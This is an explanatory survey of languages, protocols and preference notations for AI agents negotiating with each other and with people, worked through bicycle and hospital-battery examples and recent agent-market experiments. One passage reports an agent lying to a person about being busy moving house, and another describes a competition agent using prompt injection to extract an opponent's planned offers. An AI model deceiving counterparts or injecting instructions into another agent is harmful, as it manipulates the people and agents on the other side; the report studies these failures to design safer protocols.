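# Languages and protocols for negotiation and collective reasoning among AI agents and people

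## The parts of a negotiation system and the example used throughout

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain on behalf of people or organisations, exchanging messages until they agree on terms or give up. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, lists uses ranging from assigning Wi-Fi channels to managing supply chains. Bargaining is one part of collective reasoning, in which programs and people pool what they know and want to arrive at a joint plan. Most of the newer programs run on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose. Two such programs can start negotiating in English with no preparation, but it can be hard to establish afterwards what they agreed to, so designers still write special languages and rules for negotiation.

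A program of this kind is called an agent. Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, define an agent as a self-contained computer system that can act flexibly and on its own in some environment to meet its design objectives. In a negotiation, the agent sends messages on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, who is affected by the result. A deal is a settlement of all the issues under negotiation.

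### Five things to fix

A seller writes, "You can have the bicycle for £100." The buyer answers, "I'll give you £80." These two messages form a whole negotiation system. Someone who wants two programs to negotiate this way has to decide five things that the buyer and seller took for granted.

One part is the content language, the notation for what the messages are about. In our example, it only has to express an item and a number of pounds. Jennings and colleagues point out that a negotiation may cover a single issue, such as price, or hundreds, including quality, timing and penalties. The designer must also decide whether the parties may change these issues. In the most rigid system, they can only accept or reject an offer. The buyer above had more freedom and changed the value of an issue. In a still freer system, he could also have added an issue by asking for a lock as well. Content languages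 can be used with ordinary prose. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes a marketplace in which language-model agents write to each other freely but attach contract proposals in JSON, a plain format of labelled fields.

The seller's line is a proposal. The buyer's line rejects it and makes another. Proposals and rejections are message types, and they are separate from content because "£80" could also be part of a question (would you take £80?) or a piece of news (my neighbour paid £80). Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, illustrate this with a sample message in KQML, an early language for agents. An agent named joe asks for the price of a share in IBM. One field of the message holds the type, "ask-one", another holds the question, and others name the question's language and the vocabulary it uses. The reply has the type "tell" and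 gives the price, 14. Software between the two agents can route both messages without understanding their content.

Jennings and colleagues say that a negotiation system must at least let participants make proposals and respond to them. They add that negotiation is slow when the response is only yes or no, because the proposer doesn't learn what was wrong with a rejected proposal. The seller can learn which way to move from a counter-offer of £80 or from a criticism such as "the price is fine but Thursday is too late".

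The next part is the protocol, which Mohammad says defines "who can do what when". Haggling has one of the simplest protocols. One party makes an offer, the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer, and either may walk out at any time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a protocol as a set of message types with an explicit turn order and a stopping condition. After the buyer offers £80, it is the seller's turn, and the negotiation ends if she says "done".

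Those rules left the buyer free to offer £80 or £90. It chose £80 using its strategy, the private method by which a party picks its moves. Haggling leaves nearly all the difficult reasoning to strategy, but a designer can move some of it into the rules. For example, both parties could report their limits to a trusted program that sets the price halfway between them, though each would then have a reason to misreport. Economists call a rule that selects one of the feasible deals, given what each party gets without a deal, a bargaining solution. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to her, so an agent there needs almost no strategy. *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (2001) treats the choice of protocol and the choice of strategies as separate questions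 for the designer, but choosing the protocol can nearly settle the choice of strategy, as it does in this auction.

The last part is enforcement, which guards against a broken agreement, such as the seller saying "done", taking the £80 and keeping the bicycle. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, give the case of two banks settling a trade. Neither bank can control the other or look inside its software, so the meaning of their messages has to be public, or nobody could check whether a bank had kept its word. They define that meaning using commitments, in which a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring something about if a condition holds. The buyer's line becomes a commitment, with the buyer as debtor and the seller as creditor, that he will pay £80 if she hands over the bicycle. Once this is recorded, an outsider who can see whether the bicycle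 and the money changed hands can tell who is in breach without knowing what either of them was thinking.

Engineers also use "protocol" for lower-level communication standards. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another. Albayaydh and Zhao observe that these standards cover transport (how a message gets across) and discovery (how agents find each other). Neither standard guarantees that the resulting deal is efficient or that the negotiation resists manipulation. A designer who adopts them still has to decide most of the five matters.

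### What a deal is worth

Suppose the bicycle is worth £95 to the buyer, and the seller would rather keep it than sell it for less than £75. Neither knows the other's figure. Any price in between leaves both of them better off, by £20 in total. At £80 the buyer gains £15 and the seller £5, and at £85 each gains £10. These gains are utilities, numbers that express how much a party values a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines utility in this way, with zero for both parties if they don't agree. It sets the utility of a price beyond a party's limit at minus infinity, so that no gain elsewhere could make up for it.

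The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. It is zero for both here only because neither has an alternative. If a shop sells the same bicycle for £90, the buyer can gain £5 by buying there, so a price of £92, which he would otherwise have accepted, is now worse for him than no deal. Mohammad's formal definition of a negotiation adds disagreement as a special outcome alongside the possible agreements, so that each party can rank it against them.

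A deal is Pareto efficient if no other available deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. If we again leave out the shop, every price from £75 to £95 is Pareto efficient, because changing the price takes from one side exactly what it gives the other. Adding a second issue, such as whether the deal includes a lock, can change this. If the seller has no use for her lock and the buyer values it at £10, £85 for the bicycle alone is no longer Pareto efficient, because £90 for the bicycle and lock makes each of them £5 better off. Pareto efficiency is still a weak test, because £105 for the bicycle and lock also passes, even though the seller takes the entire gain.

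A principal will not put everything on this scale. One exception is a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. Nothing the other side offers compensates for breaking it. The period matters as much as the probability. If the chance of a power cut is 1 in 1,000 each night and the nights are independent, the chance of at least one power cut in a year is about 31%.

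### Precise and compositional

A negotiation is precise if both parties, and an outsider reading the record, would interpret every message the same way. Ordinary conversation is imprecise because it doesn't mark what type of message each one is. Bergemann and colleagues note that a price mentioned in free dialogue may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market. They therefore give the agents separate commands for making an offer, responding to an offer, and sending a message in plain language. Only the first two commands can produce a deal.

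Content can be ambiguous too, even in a signed contract, and the ambiguity can go unnoticed until one side wants to get out of the deal. In 1864 an English court heard a dispute over 125 bales of cotton that were to arrive in Liverpool from Bombay on a ship named Peerless. Two ships of that name were making the voyage, one leaving in October and the other in December. The seller meant the December ship and the buyer, by his own account, the October one. The judges held that the two men had never made a contract. The buyer probably also wanted to get out of the deal because the price of cotton had dropped sharply by the time the later ship arrived.

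According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Compositionality* (2004), a language is compositional if the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who understands "the bicycle for £80", "the lock for £10" and the word "if" also understands "the lock for £10 if you take the bicycle for £80". Agents using such a language can build new terms from old ones without first agreeing on what each new combination means.

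Guarantees do not behave in the same way, because two promises that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, a road tunnel has two pumps, either of which is enough to keep it dry. The tunnel operator's agent promises the electricity company to switch off the first pump at eight this evening in return for a cheaper tariff. It also promises a maintenance firm that the second pump will be out of service at the same time, so that the firm can have access to it. Either promise is safe alone because the other pump is running, but the tunnel floods if the operator keeps both.

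Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general result that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only two capabilities, one forbidden result, and a rule by which the capabilities together produce that result. Spera grants that logicians and security researchers have long known about this phenomenon and that the example is deliberately minimal. Still, where a harm requires two conditions at once, approving contracts one by one does not ensure that the whole set is safe. A compositional language helps because a program can work out from the two texts that both pumps will be off at eight, but somebody has to have access to all the promises and check them together.

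### The battery case

The following example is invented and small enough to work through by hand. A hospital and a data centre share a battery for one night. Agent H negotiates for the hospital and agent D for the data centre. They have two issues to settle. The first is the share of the battery reserved for the hospital, which can be 40, 60 or 80%, with the rest free for the data centre. The second is whether the data centre runs a large computing job in the evening (E) or later, at night (N). There are six possible deals.

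| Share reserved for the hospital | Job runs in the evening | Job runs at night |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40E | 40N |
| 60% | 60E | 60N |
| 80% | 80E | 80N |

To avoid a misunderstanding like the one about the two ships, a "share" here means a share of the battery's full capacity, and the battery is full at the start. A real contract would also need clock times for E and N.

If H and D reach no deal, the hospital and the data centre each buy their own backup power. This outcome is called the disagreement point. The hospital has also set a risk bound of a 1 in 1,000 chance that its power is interrupted that night. H must refuse any of the six deals that exceeds this bound, whatever D concedes on the timing of the job.

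The content language for this case needs little more than the six labels and a way to write the bound. "Propose 60N" combines a message type, "propose", with a piece of content, "60N". The protocol might let H make the first offer and then have H and D alternate until one accepts or time runs out. D's strategy would determine whether D answers an opening 80N with 40E or with something closer. Enforcement would need at least a meter on the battery.

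### The order of the decisions

The five parts appear together in a conversation, but a designer has to work through them one at a time, and the order matters. The designer must first decide whether to formalise the negotiation at all. Two agents can bargain in prose, and that may be good enough for negotiating over a bicycle.

If the stakes call for more, the designer starts with the content: the issues, each principal's preferences over them, and the risks each will accept. The designer then chooses the rule that selects a deal, before designing the messages, because the rule determines what the agents have to tell each other. A rule that compares both sides' utilities needs seven numbers from each agent, one for each of the six deals and one for no deal. With alternating offers, the agents need to send only a deal's label and a yes or no. At this stage the designer should also ask how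 the deal will combine with other agreements the same principals have signed, as the tunnel operator's case shows.

The designer next defines the message types and their meanings, then the protocol, and then fits both onto the agent standards already in use. If the agents are to exchange reasons as well as offers, they need more message types and rules. Authority (what an agent may sign on its principal's behalf) and enforcement come last, but they can require the designer to return to the first step. For example, if no meter can show how much charge the data centre left for the hospital, nobody can check a promise to leave 60%, and the designer has to write a different promise.

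## How AI agents bargain in plain language, and when to formalise

Designing a formal language takes work, and agents built on language models can already make deals in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents did all the buying and selling for 69 of the company's employees. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the messaging service Slack, without a set negotiation protocol or human intervention. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

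Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted for the real exchange. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, a consistent difference between the two groups should come from the model.

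People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all 782 sales in the four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Although the models were assigned at random, the agents chose which sales to make, so the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities.

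The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. These averages are limited evidence, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out. But the employees also ranked everything they had bought and sold in each run. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

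Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on sellers' prices. It also found none on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid when they asked for hard bargaining. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a dollar or so.

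Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their tastes. The agents put a pair of books in the same order as their principals 61% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would give 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent ordered about five more pairs correctly than it would have by guessing.

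The agents traded well on the information they had, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to gaps in their knowledge of their principals. Anthropic also re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions, though this time the instructions had some effect. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, adds that agents with ruthless instructions did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

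### Tougher opponents

Anthropic's employees were trading with colleagues, and few of them had much reason to bargain aggressively. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with prizes, in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote the instructions for 451 agents. The agents carried out 180,098 negotiations over furniture, a tenancy and an employment contract. A language model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

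Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned less per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents took more of the value in the deals they made, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations tended to end without a deal. These are correlations, since participants chose their own wording, and people who write warm instructions may also write better ones in other respects.

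Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, compared models instead of instructions. They had five models from 2025 play both buyer and seller, against each other and against themselves, over the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 items, some price suited both sides. For the other 200, no price did, so the right result was no deal. The table gives each model's average share of the available gain when it reached a sound deal, and the price that share would mean for the bicycle in the previous section, where the limits were £75 and £95.

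| Model | Share as buyer | Bicycle price as buyer | Share as seller | Bicycle price as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | £85.60 | 77.0% | £90.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | £86.00 | 72.6% | £89.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | £88.00 | 49.6% | £84.90 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | £88.20 | 57.7% | £86.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | £90.10 | 57.6% | £86.50 |

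As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then came down quickly enough to close 96% of the possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers but still closed the fewest deals, 86%. Newer models have replaced all five, so the exact figures are out of date. The differences between models will probably last longer, since people will keep using agents of different strengths.

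*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with many sellers, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question them in prose and receive order proposals in a fixed format. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible outcome, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

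### Which failures a formal language could repair

Project Deal varied the model and the competition varied the instructions, but neither varied the language. So we have to judge what a formal language would have changed by looking at how each failure happened.

Some failures came from missing information. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it didn't know he had one. A formal language wouldn't have supplied that fact, but it can show where information is missing. Software can flag an empty field, whereas a chat that never mentioned snowboards looks complete. Someone still has to fill in the field, and the next section covers how to find out people's preferences.

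Haiku got low prices because it bargained poorly. It asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while Opus asked $60 for the same ruby and got $65 after several agents bid for it. Putting Haiku's offers into labelled fields wouldn't have made it ask for more. A designer can make bargaining skill matter less by having a trusted program set the price from the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. This requires a very small formal language, because the program has to read those two limits.

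When offers are formal, software can easily catch an agent accepting a price outside its limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent committed him to $900. In the Yale tournament, GPT-4.1 was the seller most prone to accepting a price below its own minimum. Against o3, it did so in 11.5% of the negotiations where no good deal existed, even though its instructions told it to calculate its gain before deciding. The tournament's offers were already formal and its software logged these losses, so a few more lines of code could have compared each price with the limit and blocked the acceptance. When an agent agrees to a price in the middle of a paragraph, the check first has to work out what the agent agreed to.

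Dishonesty is harder to fix, because an agent can also lie in a structured format. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with an employee's dog blamed its slow reply on being busy "moving into my new place". It could have told the same lie in formatted fields. But if the format marks a message as a statement of fact, the recipient has a record to hold against the sender when the claim is found to be false. A record doesn't help with claims that nobody can check, such as a buyer's highest price, so for those the designer needs a rule that removes the reason to lie, like the second-price auction.

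Formal languages have their clearest advantage over plain language in resisting manipulation. Inject+Voss, one of the competition's best agents at claiming value, used messages to get its opponent to reveal the offers it was prepared to make. This is prompt injection, and it works because a language model takes in its principal's instructions and its opponent's messages as the same kind of text. When the opponent later made a worse offer than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. This lowered its overall ranking, because Vaccaro and colleagues also scored how satisfied each agent left its opponents, and Inject+Voss came in the bottom 12%.

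An attacker can't send a message like that to an agent that accepts only an item, a price and a yes or no. Most practical designs, however, keep a text channel open beside the formal one, and the attack can come through it. A formal language also doesn't prevent pressure applied through the offers themselves, since an opening price of three times cost is valid in any notation. In Magentic Marketplace, the proposals already had a fixed format, and the agents still accepted the first one they received. The fix for that belongs in the protocol, as a rule that the buyer may not choose until a deadline has passed.

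### The case for plain language

The best reason for agents to keep bargaining in prose is that it lets people trade things no designer thought of. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with the employee's dog. Two agents settled the arrangements after a long discussion, and the outing took place. A formal language designed for second-hand goods would have covered the item, its condition and its price, with no way to express this offer.

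With prose, the two sides' engineers also don't have to agree on anything beforehand. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, KQML and a later formal standard, FIPA-ACL, depended on hand-built vocabularies of concepts and were often too rigid for open-ended use. Language models already share a vast vocabulary and can clear up many misunderstandings as they go. One of the survey's examples is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A language model can ask which Springfield, as a human travel agent would.

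Agents that bargain in plain language work well enough that people want them. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs. *PieArena* (2026) reports that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students, based on 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations by agents.

There is some evidence that the chat itself helps. In the competition's transcripts, gratitude, positive language and questions were all associated with reaching a deal. A language with only "propose", "accept" and "reject" leaves no way to ask questions or give thanks, so a designer who adopts it may lose something useful. But language models may respond to pleasant wording only because they learned from human writing, and a simple program wouldn't respond to it at all.

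### The case for formalising

Project Deal also gives a good reason not to leave everything in prose. Haiku's principals got worse prices and couldn't tell. Anthropic could tell only because it had run the same market several times with different agents, which no ordinary seller can do. In the Yale tournament, the software could read every offer and had both sides' limits, so it could calculate each side's gain after every deal. Real principals would have to confide their limits to someone they both trusted, but they could then learn from a single deal how the gain had been split.

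The parties to a formal deal can also check what they have agreed. Suppose that in the battery case H has been asking for 60%, and accepts when D writes, "We'll keep at least 60% for you until the job's done." If the job runs in the evening, D's promise may lapse at ten o'clock, with most of the hospital's night still to come, and it is unclear whether D meant this. The label 60E removes this doubt, provided the designers have written down that the 60% applies all night.

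A fixed format saves computation when agents repeat the same kind of exchange. Each exchange in prose needs one large language model to write it and another to read it, while an ordinary program can handle a message with known fields using almost no computation.

Designers who do without a formal language tend to do some of the same work elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues found that most of the 18 protocols handle the delivery and format of messages well but have little built in for clarifying a request or checking that both sides understand it the same way. Developers make up for this in each application's prompts and connecting code, where the extra work is easy to overlook, and they have to repeat it for every new application.

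### Talking first and fixing the format later

A designer can combine the two approaches in a single negotiation. The Yale and Microsoft environments both use prose for discussion and a fixed format for anything binding.

Agents can also start in prose and formalise only what keeps coming up. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a system built on this idea. In its first demonstration, one agent, Alice, manages bookings for guided tours of London, and another, Bob, supplies weather forecasts. At first Alice requests forecasts and Bob replies in English, which means paying for a language model at both ends each time. After a while they negotiate a format in which Alice sends a place and a date, and Bob returns the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four words for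 the weather.

The two agents record this in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything another agent would need to take part. Each agent's model then writes a small program to handle its own side, so neither model has to run for a routine forecast. Alice labels her requests with a hash of the document, a code calculated from its text. Changing the text changes the hash, so Bob can tell whether they are using the same version. If a program fails or an unusual request comes up, the agents go back to English.

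The agents spent $0.043 negotiating the format and writing the programs, and an average exchange in English cost $0.020, so the format paid for itself on the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests to 15 services such as hotels, taxis and restaurants. A thousand requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only English and $7.67 with Agora. These costs reflect 2024 prices, and the saving depends on how often the same kinds of request recur.

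Neither demonstration tested bargaining between opponents. Bob has no reason to mislead Alice about the rain, but in a negotiation even the format can favour one side. For example, a seller who wants to keep her lock would benefit from a format that has no field for it.

The hash guarantees only that two agents have the same text. That text is prose, and each side's model writes its own program from it. If the document mentions a "share of the battery" without saying whether that means its capacity or its current charge, the two programs can disagree every night without either reporting an error. Such a mistake can also spread. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) points out that agents can share these documents without any central authority, and that agents which have never met can reuse them. When much depends on the result, a person should read the document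 before the agents rely on the programs.

### A test for choosing

A rough calculation covers two of the considerations, stakes and repetition. Let F be the cost of writing a format and getting the other side to adopt it. Let s be the running cost it saves in each negotiation, p the amount by which it lowers the chance of a serious misunderstanding, and L the loss that such a misunderstanding would cause. Over n negotiations, formalising is worth the money if

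n × (s + p × L) > F.

For the weather forecasts, L is close to zero and s is about $0.020. With F at $0.043, the format pays for itself from the third use. For a single bicycle sale, L is at most about £80. Even if a format lowered the chance of a misunderstanding by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80p at most, which is less than the cost of an hour's work. A firm that buys parts from the same suppliers every week has a large n and may also have a large L.

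The number of parties matters because any pair can misunderstand each other. Two parties make one pair, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. A single written specification can serve every pair, so p tends to grow with the group. F also grows because more people have to accept the specification, so a large group will usually do better with a short format that covers only the binding terms.

The formula doesn't easily account for the need for audit. If a court, a regulator or a board may later have to decide whether someone kept a deal, at least the binding terms should have only one possible reading for an outsider. This can be true even of a one-off deal. The conversation around the terms can stay in prose, and a copy is usually worth keeping because it may explain why the parties agreed.

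H and D's main reason to formalise is the hospital's risk bound, since the battery case has only two parties and lasts one night. Suppose a deal in prose carries a 1 in 500 chance that a misunderstanding about the battery cuts off the hospital's power that night. That is twice the 1 in 1,000 the hospital allows, even before counting equipment failure, and saving design work cannot make up for it. H and D can discuss in English why the data centre would rather run its job in the evening, but they should put the share, the timing of the job and the risk bound in a fixed notation.

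## Writing down preferences

Before H and D can use a fixed notation, their principals have to write their preferences in it. The battery case has few enough outcomes that the hospital and the data centre can simply give each one a number.

| Deal | Utility to the hospital | Utility to the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 40E | 20 | 90 |
| 40N | 40 | 85 |
| 60E | 50 | 70 |
| 60N | 70 | 40 |
| 80E | 60 | 50 |
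| 80N | 80 | 20 |
| No deal | 20 | 20 |

The hospital wants a large reserve and wants the computing job moved out of the evening, when its own demand is highest. The data centre wants the opposite on both issues. Each principal uses its own scale, so a score of 70 may not mean the same thing for both. Within a column, the numbers show how much a principal prefers one option to another, which a ranking doesn't. For example, the hospital gains 30 points when its share rises from 40% to 60%, but only 10 more when it rises to 80%.

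Lists like this soon become too long. Ten issues with five options each allow 5¹⁰ possible deals, nearly ten million, so designers look for languages in which a short statement can replace a long list. Nisan, in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, describes the choice of language as a trade-off between expressiveness and simplicity. An expressive language can represent many different preferences, and the important ones briefly, while a simple language is easy for people to understand and for computers to process.

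### Points for each issue

The usual shortcut is to score each issue separately and add up the scores. The hospital's utilities fit this form exactly. Each deal starts at 20 points, gains 0, 30 or 40 for a share of 40, 60 or 80%, and gains another 20 if the job runs at night. The deal 60N therefore scores 20 + 30 + 20 = 70. For ten issues with five options each, this method takes 41 numbers instead of nearly ten million. The best deal is also easy to find, because it has the highest-scoring option on every issue.

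Additive scores can't represent the data centre's preferences. Moving the job from evening to night lowers its score by 5 points when the hospital reserves 40% of the battery, but by 30 points when it reserves 60%. With additive scores, the drop would be the same at every share. The pair 40E and 60N would also have the same total as 40N and 60E, because both pairs contain the same four options, but the totals are 90 + 40 = 130 and 85 + 70 = 155. The drop is larger when the hospital reserves 60% because that leaves only 40% of the battery free, and the data centre needs at least 60% to keep the whole job running through a power cut at night.

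Adding an extra term of 25 points for the deal 40N corrects the formula. Every deal starts at 20 points, then gets 40, 20 or 0 points for a reserve of 40, 60 or 80%, and another 30 if the job runs in the evening. With the extra term, 40N scores 20 + 40 + 25 = 85, and the other five deals also get the correct scores. Without it, 40N would score 60, and D would wrongly choose 60E, which scores 70, even though its principal prefers 40N.

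Economists call this an interaction term. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, point out that most earlier work on negotiating several issues assumed the issues didn't interact. They give the example of engineers designing a car, who can't add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine because each depends on the other. A list of conditions can record such preferences. Each condition covers one or more issues and is worth some number of points. A long enough list can express any preference. If any two of the ten issues may interact, but no three, the list needs 761 numbers.

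Interactions between issues also make the best deal harder to find, since choosing the best option on each issue separately can miss it. Ito and colleagues designed agents that sample possible deals and submit the good ones as bids. A central mechanism then uses these bids to look for the deal with the highest total value. In large negotiations with interacting issues, this did substantially better than existing methods.

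### Rankings without numbers

Some people can say which option they prefer but not by how much. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to write down their preferences without numbers, which Boutilier and others first presented in 1999. A CP-net is a set of statements about what someone prefers, all else being equal, and the preference on one issue may depend on the choice made on another. In a common example, given in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), a diner prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish.

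The hospital's net has two statements: a larger share is better than a smaller one, and a night job is better than an evening job. So 80N beats 60N and 60N beats 60E, which means 80N also beats 60E. The net ranks 12 of the 15 possible pairs of deals. It leaves open 40N against 60E, 40N against 80E, and 60N against 80E, because in each pair the first deal is better on timing and the second is better on share. In each, the hospital would be trading share for timing, which is what H and D have to bargain over.

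The data centre's CP-net is the reverse of the hospital's, so it leaves the same three pairs unranked. It also omits the 25-point interaction term, because a CP-net records only the direction of a preference. When the reserve is 40%, that term weakens the data centre's preference for an evening job over a night job but doesn't reverse it.

*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes how hard it is to compute with CP-nets. If no issue depends on itself through a chain of other issues, a program can find the best outcome quickly by settling the issues that depend on nothing, then the issues that depend on those, and so on. Even in such a net, deciding whether one outcome beats another is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. This is a serious drawback for a negotiating agent, which has to compare offers at every turn.

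### Bids on bundles

Auctioneers face a similar problem when they sell many items at once and bidders care about combinations. Nisan's examples are a left and a right sock, which are worth more together, and a red and a green T-shirt, which may partly replace each other. Economists call items like the T-shirts substitutes, meaning that the two together are worth less than the sum of their separate values.

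The simplest statement is an atomic bid, which offers a price for one bundle of items. A bidder can join atomic bids with OR, which means that he will take any number of them that don't overlap and pay the sum of their prices. If he joins them with XOR, he will take at most one. Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, gives the formulas. If v₁ and v₂ are the values that two bids give to each bundle, then for a bundle X:

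(v₁ XOR v₂)(X) = max{v₁(X), v₂(X)}

(v₁ OR v₂)(X) = the largest value of v₁(Y) + v₂(the rest of X), over all ways of choosing a part Y of X.

Suppose a buyer wants one bicycle and sees a blue one and a red one, each worth £80 to him. If he bids £80 for the blue one OR £80 for the red one, he may win both and owe £160. No other OR bid would solve this. Bids on different bicycles don't overlap, so they can be accepted together, which makes the stated value of the pair at least the sum of the separate values. OR bids therefore can't express substitutes. With an XOR bid, the buyer can offer £80 for either bicycle and win at most one.

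XOR bids can express any valuation of bundles, but they can become very long. Suppose a bidder values each of m items at £1, regardless of what else he wins. With OR, he needs m atomic bids, one for each item. With XOR, only one atomic bid counts, and a bid for part of a bundle is priced below the value of the whole. He therefore needs a separate bid for every non-empty bundle, or 2ᵐ − 1 in all. That is 7 bids for three items, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty.

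Nisan avoids this with phantom items, which are invented items whose only purpose is to stop two bids from both winning. The buyer bids £80 for the blue bicycle and a token, OR £80 for the red bicycle and the same token. There is only one token, so he can't win both. Nisan proves that OR bids with phantom items can reproduce the other combinations of OR and XOR without becoming much longer. In *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*, Boutilier and Hoos keep complex bids short by attaching prices to parts of a logical formula.

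| Language | What it can express | Length | Computing with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive points | Issues that don't affect each other | 41 numbers for ten issues with five options each | Easy |
| Points with interaction terms | Anything, with enough terms | 761 numbers for the same issues if only pairs interact | Finding the best deal may take a long search |
| CP-net | Conditional rankings, without the size of the gaps | Short if each issue depends on few others | Best outcome is easy without loops, but comparing two outcomes can be slow |
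| OR bids | Bundles without substitutes | m bids if m items have independent values | Choosing the winning bids is hard in general |
| XOR bids | Any valuation of bundles | 2ᵐ − 1 bids for the same items | Choosing the winning bids is hard in general |

In the battery case, the table of six utilities already works like an XOR bid, since only one deal can happen. For a larger negotiation of this kind, a good approach is to start with additive points, test a few comparisons like 90 + 40 against 85 + 70, and add a term wherever the sums don't match the party's actual preferences.

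### Asking people

Few people can produce 41 consistent numbers from memory. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trouble students have with Course Match, which the Wharton School and Columbia Business School use to assign places on courses. Students give each course a value and can add adjustments for pairs of courses, so the language is additive points with interaction terms. In a laboratory experiment, students made limited use of these features and sometimes seemed to make errors.

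Saying which of two deals one prefers is easier than assigning points to them, and each answer narrows the range of possible points. Suppose we know the hospital's points for each share but not for a night job. The hospital says it prefers 60E to 40N. Going from 40% to 60% is worth 30 points, so the night job must be worth less than 30. The hospital also prefers 60N to 80E. Going from 60% to 80% is worth 10 points, so the night job must be worth more than 10. To narrow the range further, we would have to ask about hypothetical deals, such as one with a 50% share.

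Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used questions of this kind to find out how 26 people thought the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question compared two possible outcomes of the whole system on six measures, including years of life gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. After each answer, a program ruled out any weighting of the measures that conflicted with it and used the remaining weightings to choose the next question. Finding a person's six weights took about 40 questions on average, and as many as 74. People who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the study left them out.

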